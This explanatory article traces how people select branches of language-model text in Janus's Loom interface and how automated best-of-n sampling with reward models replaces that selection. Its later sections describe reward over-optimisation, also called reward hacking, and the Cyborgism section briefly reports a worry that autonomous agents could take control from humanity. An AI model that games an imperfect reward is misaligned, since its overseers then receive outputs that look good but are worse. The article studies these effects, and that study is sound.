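# From human branch selection to automated tree search over language model outputs

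## Background: sampling, branching and the Loom interface

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is to follow a given text. To write, software picks a next word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Because each pick involves chance, the same starting text can continue in many ways, and a person or a program has to decide which continuation to keep. Loom, an interface that the pseudonymous researcher Janus built for OpenAI's model GPT-3, shows the continuations as a branching tree so that a person can explore them and choose. Automated methods use a program to choose instead. In best-of-n sampling, the program scores several finished outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In tree search, it also scores unfinished outputs and stops extending those with low scores.

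### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling routine draws one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the routine draws a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit.

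*First Cloth* (2026), a web page, describes the first use of a Loom-like tool called coloom. A person typed "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and a version of GPT-4 without chatbot training continued the sentence. The most likely next token was "working", with a log probability of −1.88, or about 15 per cent (e^−1.88 ≈ 0.15), so plain sampling would start with that word in only about 15 runs out of 100.

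The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write x for the starting text and y₁, y₂, …, y_N for the tokens that follow it:

P(y₁…y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁…y_{N−1})

The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. If every token in a 20-token sentence had a probability of one half, which is high for open-ended writing, that exact sentence would turn up about once in a million runs.

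Users can adjust the randomness of sampling with a setting called temperature. Values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely, while values above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a primer for people who work with branching tools, recommends values from 0.5 to just above 1 and warns that most text generated above 1.5 is gibberish. Software can also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, then rescaling their probabilities to add up to one.

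### Why repeated runs form a tree

Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model calculates probabilities for the next one. Suppose one run of the sentence about the loom draws "working" and another draws "silent". The two runs then have different probabilities for the tokens that follow, and after a few paragraphs the texts may have little in common beyond their opening. Runs that begin with the same tokens share a trunk, which forks where their draws first differ. A branch is one of the alternative continuations of the same text, together with everything that follows from it.

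In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) called these models "multiverse generators" and described a GPT-3 writing interface they had built around the idea. The term is an analogy to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of an event happens in some branch of reality. A language model's tree of possible texts comes from the sampling procedure.

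How large is it? With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^N possible texts of length N, but nearly all of them are nonsense to which the model gives almost no probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a more informative measure, which they call the branching factor. It starts from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If H is the entropy of the model's whole distribution over continuations of length N, then e^H is the number of equally likely continuations that would carry the same uncertainty. The branching factor B spreads that number evenly over the N steps:

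B = e^(H/N)

When B = 3, the model's uncertainty about each next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens. Summing the entropy over every possible text is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled continuations at a time, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories.

In experiments, the branching factor usually fell as a text got longer, because the existing text increasingly constrained what came next. When the experimenters inserted unexpected text, the number of plausible next tokens rose again for a while. This suggests that someone exploring a tree by hand will tend to find more variety at forks near the start than at forks near the end, and that typing in a surprising phrase can bring back variety when a passage has become predictable.

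### Base models and post-trained models

How much a tree branches also depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict the text in a very large collection, mostly web pages, so it continues documents. If a user gives it a question, it may answer, but it may also add more questions, as if the document were a quiz, or change the subject. Users get better results by writing the beginning of a document in which the text they want would naturally come next.

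Most people have only used post-trained models, such as ChatGPT. Developers make these by training a base model further, typically on examples of instructions carried out well and then on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). A post-trained model answers the question, stays on the subject and avoids most offensive material.

The output of a model trained with human feedback also varies less. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022), a blog post based on conversations with Janus, gives an early example. When asked for a random number, an older GPT-3 model gave different answers on different runs, some of which were not proper answers. InstructGPT, a version trained with human feedback, mostly gave 63 at the same temperature, and otherwise usually gave 66. Rewording the request made it settle on a different number. Users of branching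 tools call this narrowing "mode collapse".

Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that this pattern extends beyond a single prompt. They compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. The gap could be much wider at the start of an output, with about 12 plausible next tokens for a base model and 1.2 for its post-trained counterpart. Because these differences compound with each token, a model with twice the branching factor of another has about a million times as many effective continuations over 20 tokens (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000).

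Yang and colleagues also gave base models a short chatbot-style opening, such as one beginning with "Sure", and the branching factor again dropped quickly. They take this as a sign that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. This is a hypothesis, and the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. It is clearer that post-training can leave a person with little to choose between, since ten continuations may be ten versions of one answer. For this reason, Loom users tend to prefer base models.

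### Loom

Janus described how Loom was made in an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay written with Nicholas Kees for the online forum LessWrong. Janus first used GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model writes the story, and soon dropped the game for free-form fiction and imagined historical scenes. AI Dungeon had a retry button, and each new attempt took about 15 seconds. Janus used it repeatedly and learned that the first continuation was typically far worse than the best of several, and that often more than one was worth continuing.

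In the original announcement of Loom, which No Categories' *Multiverse Writing* quotes, Janus complained that an AI Dungeon adventure had a single history. The game had no place to store an alternative continuation. A player could duplicate the adventure, but the game did not record that the copies had forked from the same point. Janus tried saving alternatives in linked documents, which multiplied too quickly, and then pasted them into a drawing program as a tree. The next attempt was a web application that operated many AI Dungeon games at once through an automated browser and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. One story from this period described a "Loom of Time" that prunes and weaves together timelines, and in a later branch the model produced an operating manual for it. When OpenAI gave Janus direct access to GPT-3, Janus built a tool called Loom.

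(*The Compleat Cybornaut* gives a different origin, that Loom began as a project for Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon. Janus's announcement describes a tool made for personal use, and the first-hand account is the one to prefer.)

A session in Loom starts with a piece of text, which forms the root of a tree. The user asks for a number of continuations, and each appears as a child of the root. The user reads them, selects one and asks for more. The model then receives only the text on the path from the root to the selected node, so the new continuations follow from that branch. If the user doesn't like them, they can ask for others, edit the text, or return to any earlier node and start a new branch, and the abandoned branches stay in the tree.

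Going back works so well because a base model has only its training and the current text to work from. Restoring an earlier text puts the model back in exactly the same situation, with no trace of the branches the user tried in between. The user can therefore return to a useful starting point any number of times. Kees and Janus count this among a model's advantages over a human co-author, who cannot forget an afternoon's discussion on request.

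The public version of the program, socketteer's *loom*, adds keyboard commands for moving to a node's parent, child or sibling, or back to the root. Users can also bookmark a node, merge it with its parent, save an edited passage as a new sibling, and store the whole tree in a file. They can select a single token and step through the alternatives to it. Other people have since written similar tools, including coloom. The first tree made with coloom, in June 2026, had four nodes: the person's opening words, two continuations from the GPT-4 base model, and a last one from Anthropic's model Claude.

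### Cyborgism

By the time *Cyborgism* appeared in February 2023, Loom had become the model for a research strategy in alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want from them. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand over much of this research to AI systems, with people mostly overseeing the work. Kees and Janus thought the plan would add to the danger it was meant to reduce.

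Kees and Janus based their argument on the weaknesses of the GPT models of the time, which did not pursue goals, lost track of long documents, were unreliable about current facts, and produced erratic output. Building an automated research assistant would require fixing these faults. But a system with all of them fixed would be an autonomous agent, able to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, and Kees and Janus expected that powerful agents would by default end up taking control of the future away from humanity. They also thought the benefit would be brief, because the assistants would be poor substitutes for researchers until the faults were fixed, and by the time they became really useful, a dangerous agent would be close.

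So they proposed to leave the faults alone and have a person make up for them. They describe a base model as a "simulator", meaning that it produces whatever kind of text fits its prompt and has no lasting aims of its own. The person supplies the aims, remembers where the work is going and checks it against reality. Some of the faults then become useful. Variation is a risk for a company that has to worry about its mass-market chatbot's worst answers, but it helps a researcher who reads 20 continuations and keeps only the best.

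A "cyborg", in their sense, is a person who works with a model in this way, using tools such as Loom, and has enough practice to anticipate what the model will do. Only the human steers, which sets the arrangement apart from other partnerships between people and AI. The programme aimed to build more tools like Loom and to train alignment researchers to use them.

Kees and Janus admitted that most of the evidence for cyborgism was anecdotal. Even Janus, the most experienced user, wrote that GPT-3 had been too weak to help much with alignment research directly, and had been valuable mainly for learning how such models behave. The case for cyborgism in 2023 therefore rested on what later models might do for the same users.

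### The question

In the essay, Kees and Janus also warned that even where the human is the only source of direction, it will be "really tempting to collect data about that human-generated agency and automate it", because that would save effort and let the work grow. *The Compleat Cybornaut* explains the temptation by noting that a person who has to read everything is a bottleneck, and that a purely automatic system might get much more done. Loom users can type as much as they like, but they can also steer a text for pages just by choosing which continuations to keep, which to drop and when to go back. A program that can score text can make the same kinds of choices. If its choices are good enough, the system can generate possibilities and select among them without a person. A tool meant as an alternative to autonomous AI might therefore help to build it. Whether it does depends on how much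 of the person's judgement a score can capture, and on whether the builders of automated systems have drawn on tools like Loom or developed their methods independently.

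## What a person does when selecting branches

A Loom user does more than choose between branches, which affects how much of the work a program could take over. The fullest first-hand description of that work is in the appendix to *Cyborgism*, where Janus calls the core of the method "manual iterative rejection sampling".

### Manual rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, a statistician draws samples from a source that is easy to sample and discards those that fail a test. In Janus's version, the source is a base model and the test is a person's judgement. The method is iterative because the person repeats the test after every short passage.

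In each round of the usual Loom cycle, a person generates continuations, reads them and selects one, or generates more if none is good enough. The person then decides how much of the selected continuation to keep before forking again. Janus usually forks within a paragraph.

Janus "satisfices", stopping at the first candidate that clears some threshold instead of looking for the best one. This takes fewer than five candidates on average but sometimes 100 or more, so most of what the model writes ends up off the main line. Janus's largest tree has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300.

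A person selects branches partly to control quality. A base model infers what kind of document it is continuing from the text so far, so an uncorrected mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Janus ran historical simulations on AI Dungeon, whose outputs soon turned to surrealism or horror. The historical figures stayed in character partly because Janus retried, cut short or edited any passage that damaged their personalities.

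A person also steers the text by choosing among branches. If a character in a story opens a letter and five candidates give it different contents, the person decides what the letter is about by keeping one of them, without writing any of it. Janus points out that this works for any property that differs between candidates, including style, argument and the direction of the plot.

Selection doesn't work for properties that all the candidates share. A person can also control only a few things at a time, because each extra requirement makes acceptable candidates rarer. Janus ran into this limit with the story that produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time". Janus had been selecting for revelations about something like the interface Janus had in mind, and got them, but the manual format came from the model.

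### Forking, editing, merging and stopping

Before choosing between branches, someone has to decide where the text should fork. A program can do this mechanically, for example after every 50 tokens, but many of those forks would be useless. In the middle of a familiar name, the model may give the next token a probability above 99 per cent, and forcing an alternative there mostly produces nonsense.

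Reynolds and McDonell proposed "adaptive branching". At each position, the program draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, and starts a branch from each. The text forks where the probability is spread over several tokens, but not where one token has nearly all of it and meets the threshold alone.

For example, *First Cloth*, the account of the first tree made with coloom, records a fork after "human and machine." The five most likely next tokens, with their approximate probabilities, were "working" (15.3 per cent), "and" (9.2), "weaving" (5.6), "the" (3.5) and "their" (2.8). If the program drew them in that order, a threshold of 25 per cent would give three branches. A threshold of 50 per cent would give more than five, since these five add up to only about 36 per cent.

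Token probabilities are an imperfect guide to where a fork matters. A model may assign similar probabilities to "big" and "large", which makes no difference to the story, and assign nearly all the probability to a word that sends the plot somewhere the writer doesn't want to go. Janus deliberately chooses where to fork by reading the text.

The person can also add text. Janus's additions are usually small, perhaps the first half of a sentence or a single word, and in many sessions Janus writes almost nothing. One reason is that Janus often works in styles that are hard to imitate by hand, so a longer insertion would lower the quality of the text. But even a few words can lead to continuations that the model would rarely have produced by itself.

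A writer can also merge branches, combining the setting from one with the better dialogue from another into a passage that neither run contained. In 2021 Reynolds and McDonell counted editing and merging among the things that people still did better than language models. Their interface let a node have several parents, so that separate storylines could converge on one event, and it allowed loops, which suited stories about time travel. They added "floating notes", which belonged to no particular branch, after noticing that users kept a separate text file open for passages they wanted to save.

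A person's aim can change during a session. Janus sometimes sets out to produce a particular document, but almost always expects the purpose to shift and split. A surprising candidate may fit the planned essay poorly but be a good start to a different one. The person can then keep it alongside a branch that continues the original essay, and judge the two by different standards.

Finally, the person decides when to stop, since nothing in the procedure determines when a branch is finished or no longer worth the effort. In the first coloom tree, one branch about a boy and a loom reached the length limit just after the word "Thoughts", and nobody continued it.

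A program that ranks candidates takes over choosing among them. A person still forks, edits and merges branches, revises the aim, and decides when to stop, unless a developer automates these tasks too or sets fixed rules for them in advance.

A person can select branches and still contribute little to the writing. Reynolds and McDonell found that when an interface made text easy to generate but awkward to edit or rearrange, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the text and branches the model produced. Reynolds and McDonell thought this could be fun, like playing a text adventure, and useful for exploring what-ifs, but they wanted a writing tool in which both the person and the model contributed ideas. They planned features that would make people contribute more, such as easier editing and a way to mark some branches as exploratory and others as part of the finished story.

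Janus's practice does not fit this warning well, since Janus types very little and still reports precise control. But two people who type equally little can select very differently. One may accept the first readable continuation every time, while the other rejects 30 in a row because none has the right tone. One has to measure how they select to tell them apart.

### Selection measured in bits

Information theory offers a unit for this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n candidates supplies at most log₂ n bits, so a choice between two supplies at most one bit and a choice among eight at most three. Bits from successive choices add up. Someone who makes 20 choices among eight candidates each time supplies at most

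20 × log₂ 8 = 20 × 3 = 60 bits.

Sixty bits is enough to single out one possibility from 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the person wants a kind of passage that the model produces one time in eight. A text made up entirely of such passages would appear about once in a billion billion runs without selection, but a person who selects at every step can often get close to it after reading 160 passages.

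The figure is an upper limit because many choices are predictable. If seven of the eight candidates are gibberish, anyone would pick the eighth, so the choice reveals almost nothing about what the person wanted. Someone who picks at random also gives no information about their intention.

The logarithm also helps explain why Janus forks so often. Picking the best of 100 passages at a single fork supplies at most 6.6 bits. If the person spreads the same 100 passages over 20 forks, with five candidates at each, the limit rises to about 46 bits. Forking after every word would raise it further for the same amount of text, but a reader can rarely tell from one word whether a branch is good. Forking after each paragraph still allows many choices and gives the reader enough text to judge each branch.

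The essay *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, roughly estimates how many bits selection and other kinds of input each contributed to a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. Gwern chose the best of four images in each of five to ten rounds, at less than two bits a round, for a total of under 20 bits. The written prompt also contributed under 20 bits. Gwern's earlier ratings of other images, which Midjourney uses to learn a user's taste, added about 13, and a reference image for the style added under nine. Erasing and regenerating part of the picture added about two, and choosing between two ways of enlarging it added one. The total was under 65 bits, of which selection supplied less than a third.

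These numbers are rough estimates. Gwern counted more than 9,000 ratings as about 13 bits by taking the logarithm of their number, but thousands of separate judgements could carry far more information about a person's taste. The comparison of effort is probably more reliable. Gwern estimated that the picture held about six times as much information as a careless blog illustration and took roughly 100 times the work.

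Much of that work went into rejecting broken images. Gwern considers this a waste, because a better generator wouldn't produce mangled hands, and the person could use every choice to decide what the picture should mean. Even a flawless generator would lack information about which article the picture was for and what Gwern wanted to suggest with it. Similarly, a person selecting branches of text is partly removing faults that any competent reader would notice and partly expressing a purpose that was not given to the model. An automatic evaluator can more easily take over the fault-finding.

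Each bit also takes reading time. In a comment on *Cyborgism*, one reader applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If reading and judging take half of a session, even instantaneous generation can only double the pace. The commenter guessed that human-steered models would speed up research by less than 50 per cent. As models get faster, reading and judging take up a larger share of the session.

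### Why step-by-step selection is powerful, and fragile

A small calculation shows what a person gains by selecting along the way instead of waiting for finished texts. Suppose a text has ten steps, each of which is either good or bad, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5. The chance that a complete output is good throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Generating four complete outputs and looking for a fully good one raises the chance to

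1 − (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁴ ≈ 0.4 per cent.

Now suppose the person generates four candidates for each step, keeps a good one whenever there is one, and goes on from there. The amount of generated text is the same, 40 steps in all. At each step, the chance that at least one of the four is good is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so the chance of ten good steps is

0.9375¹⁰ ≈ 52 per cent.

To reach 52 per cent with complete outputs, the person would need about 760 of them.

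But this assumes a perfect selector. If the selector picks a good candidate only 90 per cent of the time when one is available, each step succeeds with probability 0.9375 × 0.9 ≈ 0.84, and all ten steps succeed only 18 per cent of the time. If it picks one 70 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed falls to about 1.5 per cent.

| Procedure | Steps generated | Chance of ten good steps |
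|---|---|---|
| One complete output | 10 | 0.1% |
| Best of four complete outputs | 40 | 0.4% |
| Four candidates per step, perfect selector | 40 | 52% |
| Four candidates per step, selector right 90% of the time | 40 | 18% |
| Four candidates per step, selector right 70% of the time | 40 | 1.5% |

The selector's errors compound over successive steps, as the model's do. In this example, a selector who is right nine times out of ten loses about two thirds of the benefit over ten steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of success would be about 4 per cent with a perfect selector and about 0.02 per cent with this one.

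Janus's habit of generating candidates until one is good enough improves the odds further. With a perfect judge and no limit on attempts, each step takes two candidates on average, so the person would generate about 20 candidates instead of 40 and would always succeed. But if the person accepts every good candidate and also one bad candidate in ten, the chance of ten good steps drops to about 39 per cent.

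All these figures assume independence, meaning that each candidate has a 0.5 chance of being good regardless of the other candidates and the text before it. In real text, however, candidates for the same step often share a flaw, especially when a post-trained model writes them, so four candidates are less likely to include a good one than four independent tries would be. A passage can also look good but lead to a dead end that becomes apparent only a page later, which is when being able to go back to an earlier fork matters most. But a base model tends to follow good passages with more good passages, so careful early selection can make later steps easier than the calculation suggests.

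### Evidence from users

The evidence that Loom helps its users is mostly testimony. Reynolds and McDonell's five beta users together wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, and three reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before. Reynolds and McDonell also reported that flaws in the interface could easily overwhelm users or weaken their sense that the work was their own. They did not compare these users with people who wrote without a tree, or ask outside readers to judge the results.

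Janus's account is richer, but it comes from one exceptionally committed user. Some readers who commented on *Cyborgism* had similar experiences. One had tracked branches with git, a program for managing versions of code, and warned that long sessions were intense and that it became harder to tell one's own thoughts from the generated text. Janus replied that seeing several continuations side by side was steadying because it showed how arbitrary any one of them was. Another reader tried Loom after reading the essay and found it fun but sometimes frustrating.

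People still use branching tools, and newer ones record more detail. Coloom saves whether a person or a model wrote each node, along with the probabilities of the tokens that were not chosen. Such records would make it easier to study how people select branches and to train a program to imitate them.

The closest thing to a formal study of branch selection is *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that answers an open-ended question with a tree of decisions. For "Should we fear death?", the first decision might be whether to approach death as a loss or through the experience of confronting it. Each option leads to further decisions and eventually to an answer. The options at each fork are assumptions stated in words, whereas branches in Loom differ because of random draws. Software agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the trees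 in advance, so users could explore them but not extend them. A philosophy tree had 140 answers on average, and a poetry tree had 632 poems.

The researchers recruited 15 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), five for each of three tasks. The five philosophy students each developed a position with ChatGPT, wrote a short essay, explored the tree for up to 20 minutes and then revised the essay. One student reversed the essay's answer, one reorganised the essay around different readings of the question, two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one added open questions at the end.

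The second group described how an AI assistant should respond to a controversial request, such as how to cheat in an exam. They ranked four ready-made answers and wrote their description without using ChatGPT, then labelled paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Two students changed their ideal answer, and the other three kept theirs but added reasons, offers of help or factors to consider. The poetry students collected material for a poem, first with ChatGPT and then from the tree. Four of the five said they had learned something about poetry from the tree, but none said this about ChatGPT.

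With five people in each group, these counts can't support general conclusions, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The order of the sessions is just as serious a problem. Everyone used the tree second, after already working on the task, and people given more time to think about an essay often revise it whatever tool they have. In the second group, the ranking took about ten minutes and the work with the tree about 35. A fairer test would have given some students the tree first, or a second session with the original method. The researchers also relied on the students' own accounts of how much their work had changed, and had no one else judge whether it had improved. The study shows that people can use such a tree, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

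Some students raised concerns similar to the warning about passivity. One philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", though they found the tree very helpful overall. A poetry student felt the system was pushing ideas into their head. Another, who disliked nearly all the poems, was frustrated that the tree took no instructions after the initial theme, whereas they could at least tell ChatGPT not to use the second person.

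Extra time is a weaker explanation for some of the students' more specific remarks. One student in the second group noticed that a single doubtful assumption near the top of the tree had spoiled every answer below it, and asked whether there was a way to mark all of those answers as bad at once. After judging that one early step, the student didn't need to read dozens of finished answers.

The student who disliked nearly all the poems had always found it hard to say what was wrong with AI poetry. After seeing the same habits repeated across the poems, the student could name them, including the use of "you" and where the line breaks fell. The student formed this standard while choosing, so nobody could have written it as a scoring rule beforehand. Ye and colleagues concluded that the poetry students had gained more from reading many complete poems than from seeing the decisions displayed in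 the tree, which makes this part of the study closer to Loom.

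## Best-of-n sampling with a reward model

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest automatic replacement for a person choosing among continuations. A language model writes n complete outputs for the same prompt, each independently of the others, and the program returns the one that an evaluator scores highest:

y* = the output yᵢ, among y₁, …, y_n, with the highest score r(x, yᵢ)

Here x is the prompt and r is the evaluator's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the method works with almost any generator (the model that writes the outputs) and requires no extra training of it. The developer does need a score, which for open-ended text usually comes from a reward model.

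### How developers train a reward model

Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. They compare answers instead of giving marks because two people rarely use a marking scale in the same way. To turn the comparisons into scores, developers usually take a language model, add an output that produces a single number, and train it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

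P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. The training loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the rater's choice.

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a rater will choose A. If the rater does, the loss is 0.37, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training lowers A's score and raises B's, with a push more than twice as strong as in the first case. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the model can also score answers that no rater has seen.

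The formula allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used it to simulate noisy raters, who chose the answer with the lower true score in about a third of the 300,000 labels.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. A high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives, but the answer may still be poor. Best-of-n therefore returns an output even when all n are poor, whereas Janus would ask for more.

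### One fixed standard for finished text

Unlike a Loom user, a best-of-n program compares only finished outputs, so it can't combine the strong opening of one with the strong ending of another. If an output goes wrong halfway through, everything the generator writes after that point is wasted.

The program also applies the same standard to every output, whereas a person may discover what they want while reading, as one of the poetry students did in the study by Ye and colleagues. A reward model's standard comes from past comparisons, usually by many raters on many prompts, and reflects those raters' biases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of style in research papers, cites findings that raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links, emojis and answers that agree with the user's views. Raters also tend to prefer longer answers.

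A reward model can score far more text than a person can read. In the best-known experiment on best-of-n sampling, the reward model chose among as many as 60,000 outputs.

### Coverage

Suppose the generator has a probability p of producing a correct output. The chance that all n outputs are wrong is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is correct, called coverage, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each output has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, coverage (the chance that at least one output is correct) is 63 per cent for 100 outputs and 99.3 per cent for 500.

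*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage on several kinds of task kept growing as the number of samples rose by a factor of 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, one attempt with the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the problems, and 250 attempts solved 56 per cent. Programmers can run tests to find the attempt that worked. On tasks without an automatic check, picking the most common answer and picking the one that a reward model scored highest both stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though coverage kept rising.

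*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap as coverage minus the rate at which the selector returns a correct answer, and tries to narrow it by combining the scores of several weak verifiers.

A small calculation shows why the gap can be so large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by two numbers: the probability τ that it accepts a correct output and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one. Among the outputs it accepts, the share that are correct is

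τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose p is again 1 per cent, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct outputs and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Only about 15 per cent of the accepted outputs are correct, because wrong outputs are 99 times as common as correct ones. Generating more outputs doesn't raise this share, since n does not appear in the formula. If the verifier accepted only one wrong output in a thousand, the share would be 90 per cent. The harder the task is for the generator, the lower the verifier's false acceptance rate must be to maintain the same share.

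### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-n changes which outputs a user is likely to see. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output that the program might return, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely it has become than under the generator alone, and then averages over the outputs the program returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n,

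KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from replacing each output's score with its percentile u, the fraction of the generator's outputs that score lower. For a single random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this density, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

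Researchers long treated the expression as the exact value of the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good output, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the expression keeps growing with n, without limit. The expression is accurate when the generator is unlikely to write the same output twice in n tries, as with most long texts.

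Beirami and colleagues also showed that the chosen output gets a higher evaluator score than a fresh output from the generator at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh output has at least a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest among all n + 1 outputs.

| n | Upper limit on KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 output appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.04% |
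| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 0.16% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 9.5% |

The limit grows slowly, and best-of-n can return only what the generator can write. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that some rare outputs earn high scores they don't deserve, and that the program finds them only if they are common enough or n is large enough. The last column of the table uses the coverage formula to calculate the chance of finding such an output. At n = 16 one hardly ever turns up, but at n = 10,000 one turns up 63 per cent of the time. A larger n produces more excellent answers and more answers that the evaluator overrates.

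### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a program selects so hard on an imperfect score that true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI made the first careful measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then selected among the outputs of a GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored the selected output.

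As n grew, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve is a parabola that starts at zero, which represents the generator's average quality. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the selected output is worse on average than a random one. The researchers chose this form from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

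Because d grows slowly with n, the decline can be gradual. If α is four times β, the gain peaks at d = 2, or about 150 outputs. It is still 95 per cent of its peak at 1,000 outputs and about 66 per cent at 60,000, and would disappear only at around 24 million.

Proxies that were larger or trained on more data reached higher peak gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to start with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

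Random error in the score would not be enough to explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the winning output's lead in score then comes from quality and half from noise, so choosing from more outputs still raises true quality, but half as fast as it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training comparisons, so the proxy scores them higher even at lengths where the extra text adds nothing.

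One of their examples shows how uneven this is for a single prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the output that the proxy scored highest was "A sponge" among ten, a description of a tornado among 100, and a definition of a pothole among 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado answer well below "A sponge" but the pothole answer slightly above it. The smooth curve appears only after averaging over many prompts.

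The pothole example also shows that the gold model is a reward model with its own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. It shows how a proxy departs from the gold model it learned from, and results with real human judgement could be better or worse.

### When a larger n helps

Later work asked when the fall happens. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal selector. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and constant factors left out, it is

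shortfall ≲ C·ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the generator's outputs, and C measures how much more likely the ideal outputs would have to become. If the aim is just a correct answer and the generator gives one with probability p, C is 1/p.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good output is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows, because a reward model's small average error can come entirely from a few rare outputs that it badly overrates, and each extra draw is another chance to sample one. The best n balances the two terms, but a developer rarely knows ε or C, and both differ from prompt to prompt.

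Even with the best n, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε. For an error ε of 0.001, the shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n comes close to the best possible result when no ideal output needs a much larger boost in probability than the others. Huang and colleagues think this is usually the case when answers are either right or wrong. They expect best-of-n to do worse when quality varies more finely, as with the correctness of a whole proof.

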